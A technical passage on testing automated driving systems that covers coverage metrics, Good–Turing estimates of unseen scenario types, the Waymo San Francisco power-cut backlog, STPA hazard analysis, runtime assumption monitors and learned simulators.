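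*ComOpT* (2021) builds its list of tests one at a time. In its example, each test has a type of weather, a manoeuvre and a road shape. The first test is driving straight ahead on a straight road in sunshine, which covers three pairs. An optimisation program then looks for the test that adds the most new pairs, and picks a U-turn at a T-junction in the rain, which adds three more. Engineers can exclude combinations that make no sense. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that this method found many failures in Apollo, the driving software from the GoMentum tests.

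Pairwise coverage can miss any fault that needs three or more conditions at once. For example, a camera might fail to detect a white lorry only when the sun is low and the road is wet. A list of 29 tests contains at most 29 × 120 = 3,480 of the 15,000 triples, so at least 77% are never tested. At least 95% of four-parameter combinations are never tested either.

How much this matters depends on what causes the failures. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies of real-world software in which tests of two- to four-way combinations could find more than 90% of the failures. It also argues that covering arrays suit object-detection neural networks because combinations of discrete properties can cause these networks to make errors. The figure for ordinary software only weakly supports this argument, because a network's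 output can depend on thousands of pixels that no listed parameter directly controls.

Like any fixed list of tests, a covering array also misses faults between the chosen values. The 2019 paper's tool, Sim-ATAV, therefore uses a covering array for discrete parameters and searches the continuous ones by falsification. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes another approach, in which the array specifies intervals and a second step draws values from them, often according to how frequently they occur on the road. Some engineers then group the resulting tests and run only the one at the centre of each group, which saves time but leaves out the extremes.

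### Weighting by exposure

The measures so far give every bin the same weight, even if one contains half of all real cut-ins and another almost none. Engineers who know the exposure distribution can instead add up the shares of real encounters in the bins they have tested:

$$C = \sum_{i\ \text{tested}} p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of real encounters in bin i. Suppose all real gaps are between 5 and 40 m, and 2% of them are below 15 m. Tests at gaps of 15 m and above fill five of the seven bins, or 71%, but their coverage by exposure is 98%.

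This number limits what the engineer can conclude. If the system fails in at most a share r of real encounters within the tested bins, and its behaviour in the others is unknown, then

$$P_{\text{fail}} \le rC + (1-C).$$

Even if r is zero, the engineer can't rule out a failure rate of 2%. To claim a failure rate of one in a million, the engineer would need to run tests in bins that contain all but one in a million real encounters.

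Exposure-weighted coverage can also be high when the most dangerous situations are untested. In the earlier reweighting example, close cut-ins made up 2% of total exposure but 29% of the system's collisions. An engineer could reach 98% coverage without testing any of them, so it helps to report the unweighted share of situations covered as well.

Some recent measures use weights unrelated to exposure. *WM-Cov* (2026) calculates coverage separately for several dimensions, including the ODD, agent interaction, risk level and failure type, and combines the results with coverage of selected pairs. The user gives each dimension a weight, but all bins within a dimension count equally. Because failure type is one of the dimensions, a system that fails in fewer ways can get a lower coverage score from the same tests.

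### Taxonomies and ISO standards

Before engineers can define bins, they need a list of the dimensions that might matter. Layered models sort the contents of a road scene so that engineers can check one group at a time. A common version has six layers:

1. the road network, with its markings and signs
2. structures beside the road, such as buildings
3. temporary changes, such as roadworks
4. moving objects, including vehicles and pedestrians
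5. weather and light
6. digital information, such as radio messages from traffic lights

The cut-in program varies only the fourth layer.

The International Organization for Standardization has published a series of standards for test scenarios. ISO 34502 provides a framework for evaluating safety with scenarios. It groups sources of danger by whether they affect perception (low sun, for example), the traffic situation (a cut-in) or control of the vehicle (a strong crosswind). ISO 34503 is a taxonomy for describing an ODD, with scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements as its main branches. ISO 34505 covers evaluating scenarios and deriving test cases from them.

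A fourth standard, ISO 34504, provides tags for sorting scenarios. De Gelder and colleagues suggest that developers who describe their ODD using ISO 34503 measure its coverage with the matching ISO 34504 tags. ASAM's *Normative references* (2024) says the OpenSCENARIO DSL is ready to support ODD definitions based on ISO 34503, so engineers could use `cover` statements to count tests for each entry in the definition.

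The number of categories grows quickly with the number of entries. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) counts $2^n$ classes for n features that are each present or absent, which is more than a million for 20 features. Arranging the features in a tree removes impossible classes. For example, a car can't overtake on a single-lane road, so only three of the four combinations of "several lanes" and "overtaking" remain.

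A coverage score does not reflect features left off the list. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, notes that when methods group similar scenarios automatically, their coverage depends on whether the predefined features are complete.

### The coverage of a motorway dataset

De Gelder and colleagues tested their measures on the highD motorway recordings. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the ego and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories, such as cut-ins and overtaking. They also used 18 tags, which describe the types of the surrounding vehicles, their positions and their movements. If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, the coverage is

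$$\frac{1}{180\,n}\sum_{L}\sum_{C}\min\big(n,\,N(L,C)\big),$$

where 180 is the number of combinations and n is the number of examples required for each.

The dataset has at least 10 examples of every combination, so its coverage for n = 10 is 100%. For n = 100, nine combinations have too few examples, and the coverage calculated from the published counts is 96.6%. This average is high even though only 12 recordings show the ego changing lanes with a vehicle behind it in the adjacent lane while a nearby vehicle changes lanes to the right. None of the 18 tags concerns weather or light, so a score of 100% is no evidence that the dataset covers rain or darkness.

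The group also measured how much of the driving data the scenarios covered. At least one of the 10 categories applied in about 75% of moments. In the rest, there was no other vehicle nearby or none that fitted a category. Adding a category for an ego vehicle with no vehicle ahead would raise the figure to 100% without any new data. De Gelder and colleagues note that very general categories, such as driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also achieve 100%. Software that wrongly detects scenarios can also raise the score.

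### Estimating the share of unseen events

No list includes a type of event that nobody has thought of, but recordings contain some information about how common such events are. Suppose a fleet has recorded N independent encounters, and type i has probability $p_i$. The next encounter is of a new type if its type did not appear among the first N, which has probability

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^N.$$

Nobody knows the values of $p_i$, but engineers can count $N_1$, the number of types that appear exactly once. For type i to be one of these, one of the N encounters must be of that type and the other N − 1 must not. The expected number is therefore

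$$\mathbb{E}[N_1] = \sum_i N\,p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}.$$

Dividing by N gives the first formula again, with N − 1 instead of N. The difference is negligible for thousands of encounters, so the probability of a new type is approximately

$$\frac{N_1}{N}.$$

Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. If 30 types appear exactly once in 10,000 encounters, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about 30/10,000, or 0.3%. If one of the 10,000 encounters is removed at random, there is the same 0.3% chance that its type is missing from the rest, because this happens only for the 30 types that appeared once.

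Good published the method in 1953, and researchers have also applied it to language. *Two Questions about Data-Oriented Parsing* uses the general form, which also corrects the frequencies of types that have already appeared. The estimate itself has a margin of error. If another 15 types appeared exactly twice, a common approximation gives a standard error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{N_1+2N_2}}{N} = \frac{\sqrt{30+30}}{10{,}000} \approx 0.08\%,$$

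where $N_2$ is the number of types that appeared twice. The true probability would then probably be between 0.15% and 0.45%.

At a probability of 0.3% per encounter, a car with 20 encounters a day would meet a new type about every 17 days. This probability is also higher than the 0.19% failure rate that ScenicProver's bound allowed for the drone. A developer who knows nothing about how a system handles new types can't claim an overall failure rate below 0.3%, however well the system performs on known types.

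The estimate is valid only if conditions stay the same. Encounters recorded in summer don't show how many new types the fleet will meet in winter or in another country.

The encounters also have to be independent. Suppose two cars drive together and both record every event. The 30 types that used to appear once now appear twice, and the estimate drops to zero, although the second car has recorded nothing new.

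Finally, engineers must agree on how to sort events into types. The estimate is 100% if they distinguish every difference in speed and distance, because each encounter is then unique, and zero if they use only "near another vehicle" and "not near another vehicle". The recordings must also contain the parameters that distinguish the types, so the types cannot include hazards that no recorded parameter expresses.

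### How many recordings a complete catalogue needs

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) ask how many recordings it takes to see every known category at least once, plus one hypothetical new category with a chosen frequency. This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many packets of cereal someone has to buy to get every picture card.

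One study used three-second clips from the highD dataset, each with a target vehicle and up to eight others. A neural network sorted 9,841 training clips into catalogues with 64, 128 and 253 categories. The study then used the frequency of each category to simulate how many clips would be enough to include every category with 95% probability.

| Frequency of the new category | Clips needed with 64 categories | With 128 categories | With 253 categories |
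|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

If the new category is much rarer than all the others, the number of clips needed depends almost entirely on its frequency. By the formula for clean runs, a 95% chance of seeing a category with frequency p requires about 3/p clips. That gives 300,000 clips for a frequency of 1 in 100,000, close to the values in the last row. Roßberg and colleagues call their results approximate because they limited the number of simulations to 100,000, but this agreement suggests that the limit made little difference.

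In the first row, the jump from 3,853 to 29,986 comes from the known categories. Judging by the formula, the 128-category catalogue probably includes at least one category with a frequency of about 1 in 10,000, which is a single clip in a training set of this size. By the group's criterion, the 9,841 clips are therefore enough for the 64-category catalogue but not for the 128-category one. Hauer and colleagues had earlier found that the number of categories made almost no difference, but their artificial datasets had at most 45. Roßberg and colleagues conclude that there is still no reliable way to choose the right number.

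A set of recordings can pass this test and still miss many types of event. Suppose 100 other types each make up 1 in 10,000 encounters. A set of 9,841 recordings would miss about 37 of them, which together make up about 0.37% of encounters. The Good–Turing estimate includes this combined frequency, whereas the coupon calculation considers only one new category at a time.

The frequencies in the catalogue also differ from those on the road, because the group chose roughly equal numbers of clips in which the target vehicle stayed in its lane, moved left or moved right. The network has no category for unknown scenarios, so it would assign even a clip of a car driving the wrong way to the most similar existing category.

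## Interactions the models leave out

An environment model can lack an interaction because the language cannot express it or because nobody thought to include it. OpenSCENARIO limits what engineers can express in some ways. For example, its DSL has no built-in frequencies.

Scenic has fewer such limits, because a behaviour can contain ordinary Python code that records earlier encounters, manages a queue or calls a driver model trained on recorded traffic. The simulator still restricts what can happen in a run. If it can't model a traffic light that has lost power, for example, an engineer has to extend it before a program can include one. But when an interaction is missing from a Scenic program, it is usually because the program's author left it out, and a more powerful language wouldn't change that.

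*Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty about an environment. Designers may not know the value of a parameter, such as how hard the driver ahead brakes. They may know which variables matter, such as the positions and speeds of all nearby cars, but not the rule by which they change. Or they may not know all the variables, or even all the agents. Seshia notes that many techniques exist for estimating parameters, but considers unknown rules and variables much harder. The fitted distributions and coverage bins described earlier all deal with quantities that someone has already identified.

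### New objects, changing habits and negotiation

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when ferries in Washington State couldn't unload because the rental cars on board wouldn't start. A local rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, as every parked car does on a ferry. Someone writing a scenario program for a ferry terminal could easily include one car that doesn't start, but they would have to know about the device to make all of the company's cars fail on the same crossing.

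Some failures involve familiar objects. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles issued the order to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, in November 2026. Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Roadworks are a standard part of the third layer of the six-layer model, so the category was well known. Any gap must have been in the details of how Waymo modelled roadworks, or in the driving software.

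People can also change their behaviour as they get used to automated vehicles. For example, drivers might notice over several months that a company's cars always brake for them, and begin to cut in more closely. The system in the cut-in example had a collision rate of 4.6% when small gaps were rare and 16.1% when all gaps from 5 to 40 m were equally likely. If close cut-ins became as common as in the second case, the collision rate would more than triple without any change to the software.

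An engineer could write this in Scenic by making the distribution of gaps depend on the number of months since launch. The numbers are hard to find because recordings from before the launch contain no drivers who have adapted to the system. Seshia and colleagues have used driving simulator experiments to build models of human drivers. Engineers could repeat such experiments with the same volunteers over several weeks, but people may behave differently in a simulator than on the road. Leveson and Thomas mention a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking because pilots braked harder and for longer than they would in a real aircraft. They did so because the software didn't reproduce the slight forward tilt of an aircraft as it comes to a stop.

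Negotiation adds another difficulty, because each party acts on a prediction of the other. Suppose a human driver and an automated car meet on a street too narrow for both. If both go, the driver loses 10 seconds. If she waits, she loses 4 seconds when the other car goes and 2 seconds when it also waits. If she goes and the other car waits, she loses nothing. Let p be the probability that she gives to the other car going. For her, going is quicker on average if

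$$10p < 4p + 2(1-p), \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p < 0.25.$$

If the automated car has gone first in 40% of such meetings, an experienced driver waits. If engineers then make the car more cautious, so that it goes first in only 10% of them, she will learn to go first. A Scenic behaviour with a fixed rule would make her wait for both versions of the software. A fixed rule makes it easy to compare systems in a single encounter, but it misrepresents her behaviour here because her expectations depend on which version she has been meeting.

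The planner in the automated car also predicts the driver. If engineers retrain it on her new behaviour, it may go first more often, which changes p again. A program could represent this feedback by simulating many encounters and updating the driver's expectations after each one, but its author would need a theory of how people form those expectations.

Vehicles in the same fleet can also affect each other because they may run the same software, use the same mobile network and depend on the same support staff. The Scenic experiments described so far tested one system at a time and included no support staff.

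### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut across about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in intersections to wait for instructions. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* mentions 63 reported cases. According to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*, a city official testified that police had to help move cars at at least four intersections, and that a city employee who called Waymo spent nearly an hour on hold.

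Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and they take turns. Occasionally, a car sends staff a request to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived close together that they backed up, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks during its early deployment and said they had worked in smaller power cuts.

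Waymo had therefore encountered dark signals before, but not with so many cars needing help at the same time. At a hearing in March 2026, the company said about 70 people are on duty at any time to assist its global fleet. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) put the fleet at more than 2,500 vehicles.

The published averages don't explain the backlog. Spread evenly over six hours, the 7,000 crossings would come to about 19 per minute. Even if every crossing required a check, 70 people could keep up as long as each check took less than 3.6 minutes. But a sudden burst of requests could cause delays. If 300 cars sent requests at the same moment and each check took a minute, the last car would wait five minutes. Slower checks, requests from other cities or lost connections would make the wait longer.

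Outsiders can't tell which of these happened. SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) reports that a Waymo lawyer declined to tell state regulators how many cars had stalled because of the delays, calling the number a trade secret.

To reproduce the event, a scenario program would have needed at least the following variables:

| Variable | Effect | In Waymo's account |
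|---|---|---|
| Which signals are dark across the city | One power cut leads to requests from many cars | Yes |
| How often a car requests a check | Affects the load on staff | "Occasionally", with no figure |
| Number of Waymo cars near dark signals | Affects the load on staff | No figure |
| Staff on duty and time per check | Determines how long cars wait | Delays mentioned, but no figures |
| Congestion and police directing traffic | Changes when and how a car can cross | Yes |
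| Information about the power cut sent to cars | Lets cars cross more decisively | Yes, as a later improvement |
| An instruction to pull over and park | Takes cars off the road | Yes |
| Mobile network coverage | A car without a connection gets no reply | No, but CBS News reports a loss of coverage |

An engineer thinking about only one car might write `reply = Range(5, 60)` for the reply delay in seconds. Even with the right range, the program would draw each run's delay independently. During the power cut, many cars had long delays at once, and some blocked others. A post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam could require moving certain robotaxis first. This may be difficult if the people assisting the cars treat each one as independent.

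Scenic could express every variable in the table. A shared list of waiting cars and a function that removes one whenever a member of staff becomes free would take a few lines of Python. The main constraint would be computing time. In the VAST experiments, each run with a single car running Autoware took 100 to 160 seconds, so simulating 300 cars with their full driving software would be slow. But a study of the queue could replace each car's driving software with a simple rule that sends a request and waits. Waymo hasn't said whether its own simulations included anything like this.

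Waymo responded to the power cut by giving its cars more information about outages. In July 2026, ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations. The city's mayor called for statewide standards for major events as well as emergencies. Information about outages helps little in a holiday crowd, but the number of cars and support staff could matter in both situations. An earthquake could knock out traffic signals, cut connections and block roads at once. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in the Cyprus Mail report that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

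### Accidents without a failed component

According to Waymo, no part of its own system had broken. Leveson and Thomas argue that accidents can result from interactions between components that all meet their requirements. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs signalled a landing. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements didn't mention it, so the software shut down the engines 40 m above the surface.

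Traditional safety analysis examines each component separately and then combines the results. According to Leveson and Thomas, this works only if components behave the same way alone as together, and if feedback loops and other indirect interactions don't affect them. A queue of cars that share staff violates both conditions.

Contracts between components partly answer this objection, because a proof about the whole system has to connect one component's guarantee to the next one's assumption. The lander's engine software would assume that a signal means the legs have touched the ground. An engineer trying to prove that assumption would discover the problem only if the sensor's contract included the false signals. Otherwise, the proof would succeed and the spacecraft would still crash.

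The requirement for the whole system can also be wrong. If the only rule is that the car must not hit anything, a robotaxi that stops at a dark signal and stays there would pass the test. Engineers would also need a rule that the car must clear the intersection within a certain time, similar to the rule that kept ScenicProver's drone from flying away.

### Why no list of variables is complete

Poddey, Brade and colleagues at the engineering company Bosch raise a more basic objection in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019). They argue that public roads have infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions, so no formal description can include them all. New ones can also appear after a system's release.

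The right description of the environment depends on the system's design. Metal structures matter to a car with radar, but heat radiation may not matter until someone adds a thermal camera. The system's purpose is also partly unstated, because people can judge a particular situation when they see it but can't list every situation in advance.

Poddey and colleagues warn of what they call a misleading argument. Suppose a team believes that traffic lights fail one at a time, designs its driving software on that basis, and writes a Scenic program with one dark signal per run. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the team can claim a success rate of at least 99.93% at 99.9% confidence. The calculation is correct for the program, but the tests share the design's mistaken assumption. Poddey and colleagues consider this worse than no evidence, since the tests seem to support a false claim. Adding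 detail to the program wouldn't help unless the team revisited its decision to exclude larger power cuts.

A model can still be useful when the number of possible situations is infinite, because most differences between situations, such as the colour of a distant house, rarely affect the result. For a failure rate, the important quantity is how often the system fails in situations outside the model. The Good–Turing estimate measures part of this, but only while conditions stay the same. Without rejecting models or testing, Poddey and colleagues aim for a system without unreasonable risk and want developers to keep checking their assumptions after release.

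### Finding missing interactions before release

Closed-loop simulation can reveal interactions that nobody planned. In the CARLA red-light tests, both cars often merged into the same lane, although the Scenic program contained no instruction to do so. Similarly, a simulation of 300 cars that share 70 staff could produce a backlog that nobody wrote into the program. But the cars and staff have to be in the same run. Simulating one car with a fixed reply time won't produce the backlog, however many times it is run.

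Hazard analysis can help engineers decide what to include. In STPA, the method that Leveson and Thomas teach, analysts draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For each control action, they consider what happens if someone doesn't take it, takes it when it is unsafe, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. At a dark signal, one control action is a staff member's confirmation that a car may cross. If the confirmation comes too late, the car blocks the intersection. The delay may depend on the number of requests and the number of staff, so the scenario program needs to include both.

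*STPA Systems Approach to Scenario Generation* (Khastgir, 2021) turns such hazards into test scenarios and defines pass criteria for each, which addresses missing requirements as well as missing variables. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates scenarios from unsafe control actions, runs them and calculates their coverage.

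The results still depend on what the diagram includes. If analysts draw one car and one member of staff, they may notice that a reply can be late but miss the effect of hundreds of other cars. *UniSTPA* (2025) notes that earlier studies of automated driving mainly analysed individual modules. *Missing no Interaction* describes finding overlooked interactions as still mostly a creative task and proposes STPA as a more systematic approach.

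Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many others. This is evidence that STPA is better than those methods, but the comparisons can't show how many causes every method missed, including STPA. STPA also doesn't supply the probabilities that a Scenic program needs.

### Monitoring assumptions on the road

If engineers can't be sure that their assumptions always hold, they can have the system check them during operation. Seshia calls his version introspective environment modelling. It starts with the system S and its specification Φ and looks for an assumption Ψ about the surroundings such that

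$$S \models (\Psi \Rightarrow \Phi)$$

in every environment consistent with a model of the sensors. The system must be able to check Ψ quickly from its own state, its sensor readings and its outputs. Ψ should also fail well before Φ does, so that the system has time to react. Ideally, Ψ is the weakest assumption that meets these conditions, because a stronger one would cause unnecessary alarms.

In Seshia's example, an automated car drives at 20 m/s past a line of slow cars in the next lane, any of which might pull out. He assumes a braking distance of 40 m and a stopping time of 2 seconds. The lanes are 3 m wide and the cars at most 2 m wide, which leaves at least 1 m between cars centered in adjacent lanes. The resulting assumption is that the nearest car moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and the next one at less than 0.5 m/s. The other cars are beyond the braking distance and need no limit.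 The system checks every few milliseconds that the assumption holds and switches to a more cautious mode if it doesn't.

The example also shows how a mistake can carry over into a monitor. A car travelling at a steady 20 m/s covers 40 m in 2 seconds, but it takes 4 seconds if it brakes evenly to a stop over that distance. In those 4 seconds, a car near the end of the braking distance that drifts sideways at 0.3 m/s would move 1.2 m, enough to cause a collision, but a monitor with a limit of 0.5 m/s would raise no alarm.

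Seshia also describes software that automatically finds assumptions for simplified traffic on a grid. It treats driving as a game between the system and its environment and maps every way in which the environment can force a violation. It then looks for the lowest-weight set of moves to rule out, at least T steps before any violation. In one example, car A must keep car B in sight while car C might get between them. With T = 1, the software returned three combinations of moves by B and C that must not occur. Seshia notes that the method is hard to apply to large problems and that its sensor model is very simple.

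Other researchers have monitored different assumptions. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) calculates which outputs of a perception network keep the rest of the system safe, then checks for those outputs during operation because a formal proof about the network is infeasible. In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016), a monitor checked whether design assumptions still held for a simulated service robot. The robot remained safe in a wider range of surroundings than those assumptions covered. A tutorial on VerifAI by Torfah, Junges and colleagues also stresses how monitors help keep a system safe during operation.

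For a robotaxi at a dark traffic signal, one assumption could be that staff reply within 30 seconds. The car can check this with a clock, but it will have stood at the intersection for half a minute before it detects a failure. The company could get an earlier warning by tracking the number of unanswered requests, and could then send cars away from dark signals before the queue grows too long.

A cautious response to an alarm can cause problems when many cars make it at once. In San Francisco, cars requested checks in uncertain situations, and so many did this at the same time that it caused delays. If every car instead pulled over when its monitor raised an alarm, they might run out of places to stop. Engineers therefore have to test the response with a whole fleet.

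A monitor also can't check an assumption that nobody has identified. Poddey and colleagues write that developers may then discover the mistake only when it causes a serious loss that their existing models can't explain. They recommend monitors that don't share the limitations of the model they check. For example, a monitor that uses the same camera software as the planner won't detect a pedestrian that the software misses.

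### Learned simulators

Engineers can also let a neural network learn how the environment looks and behaves. A traffic simulator trained on recordings predicts how road users move, so it can reproduce a driver who hesitates halfway through a lane change without anyone writing a rule for it. Some newer models also generate the sensor data.

Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model. The company adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a large collection of videos. The Waymo version produces camera images and lidar data. Engineers can control the car's driving actions, the layout of the scene and the behaviour of other road users, or describe what they want in words. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant.

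The model can also show what might have happened if the car had taken a different route from the recorded one. According to Waymo, simulators that only reconstruct recorded scenes break down visually when the new route differs too much. Waymo says long interactions, such as two vehicles negotiating passage in a narrow lane, are harder to simulate because they take more computation and it is harder to keep the quality stable. It has developed a more efficient version of the model for such scenes.

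Waymo calls the results hyper-realistic and shows videos of them, but its announcement includes no measurements of realism. One way to measure the realism of simulated traffic is to start many simulations from a recorded scene and calculate the probability of what really happened under those simulations. A common score is the average logarithm of that probability.

Such an average can hide errors in rare events. Suppose drivers brake hard after one cut-in in 1,000, but the simulator makes this happen only once in 10,000. Compared with a perfect simulator, the average score falls by

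$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.0001} + 0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{0.9999} \approx 0.0014.$$

This difference would be easy to miss, but if the system under test fails only when the other driver brakes hard, it would make the simulated failure rate ten times too low. A simulator can also score well on recordings and still mispredict how other drivers react to a system that drives differently from the drivers recorded.

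Engineers can compare generated sensor data with real recordings of ordinary streets, but there are few real recordings of a robotaxi meeting an elephant. Waymo says its model is most realistic when it converts an actual dashcam video into a simulation.

Learned simulators also make assumptions harder to inspect. A reader of a Scenic program can see that it draws gaps uniformly from 5 to 40 m, and can object. In a neural network, the corresponding assumption is spread across the parameters. Engineers can generate 10,000 cut-ins and plot the gaps, but they learn only about the quantities they measure, and retraining the network may change the results.

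A request for a tornado or a busy street doesn't include how often such a scene occurs, so the failure rate across a set of requests depends on which scenes the writers chose to request. To convert it into a failure rate for real traffic, engineers would need the probability density of the generated scenes, which many generative models don't provide in a usable form.

Engineers could combine the two approaches by using a scenario program to set the events and their frequencies, and a learned model to generate the drivers' movements and the sensor data. Waymo's layout controls already include the state of traffic signals, so a program could switch off all the signals in a generated scene. The program would still need its own model of the support staff and their queue of requests, because the controls Waymo describes cover only the road scene and the car's driving.
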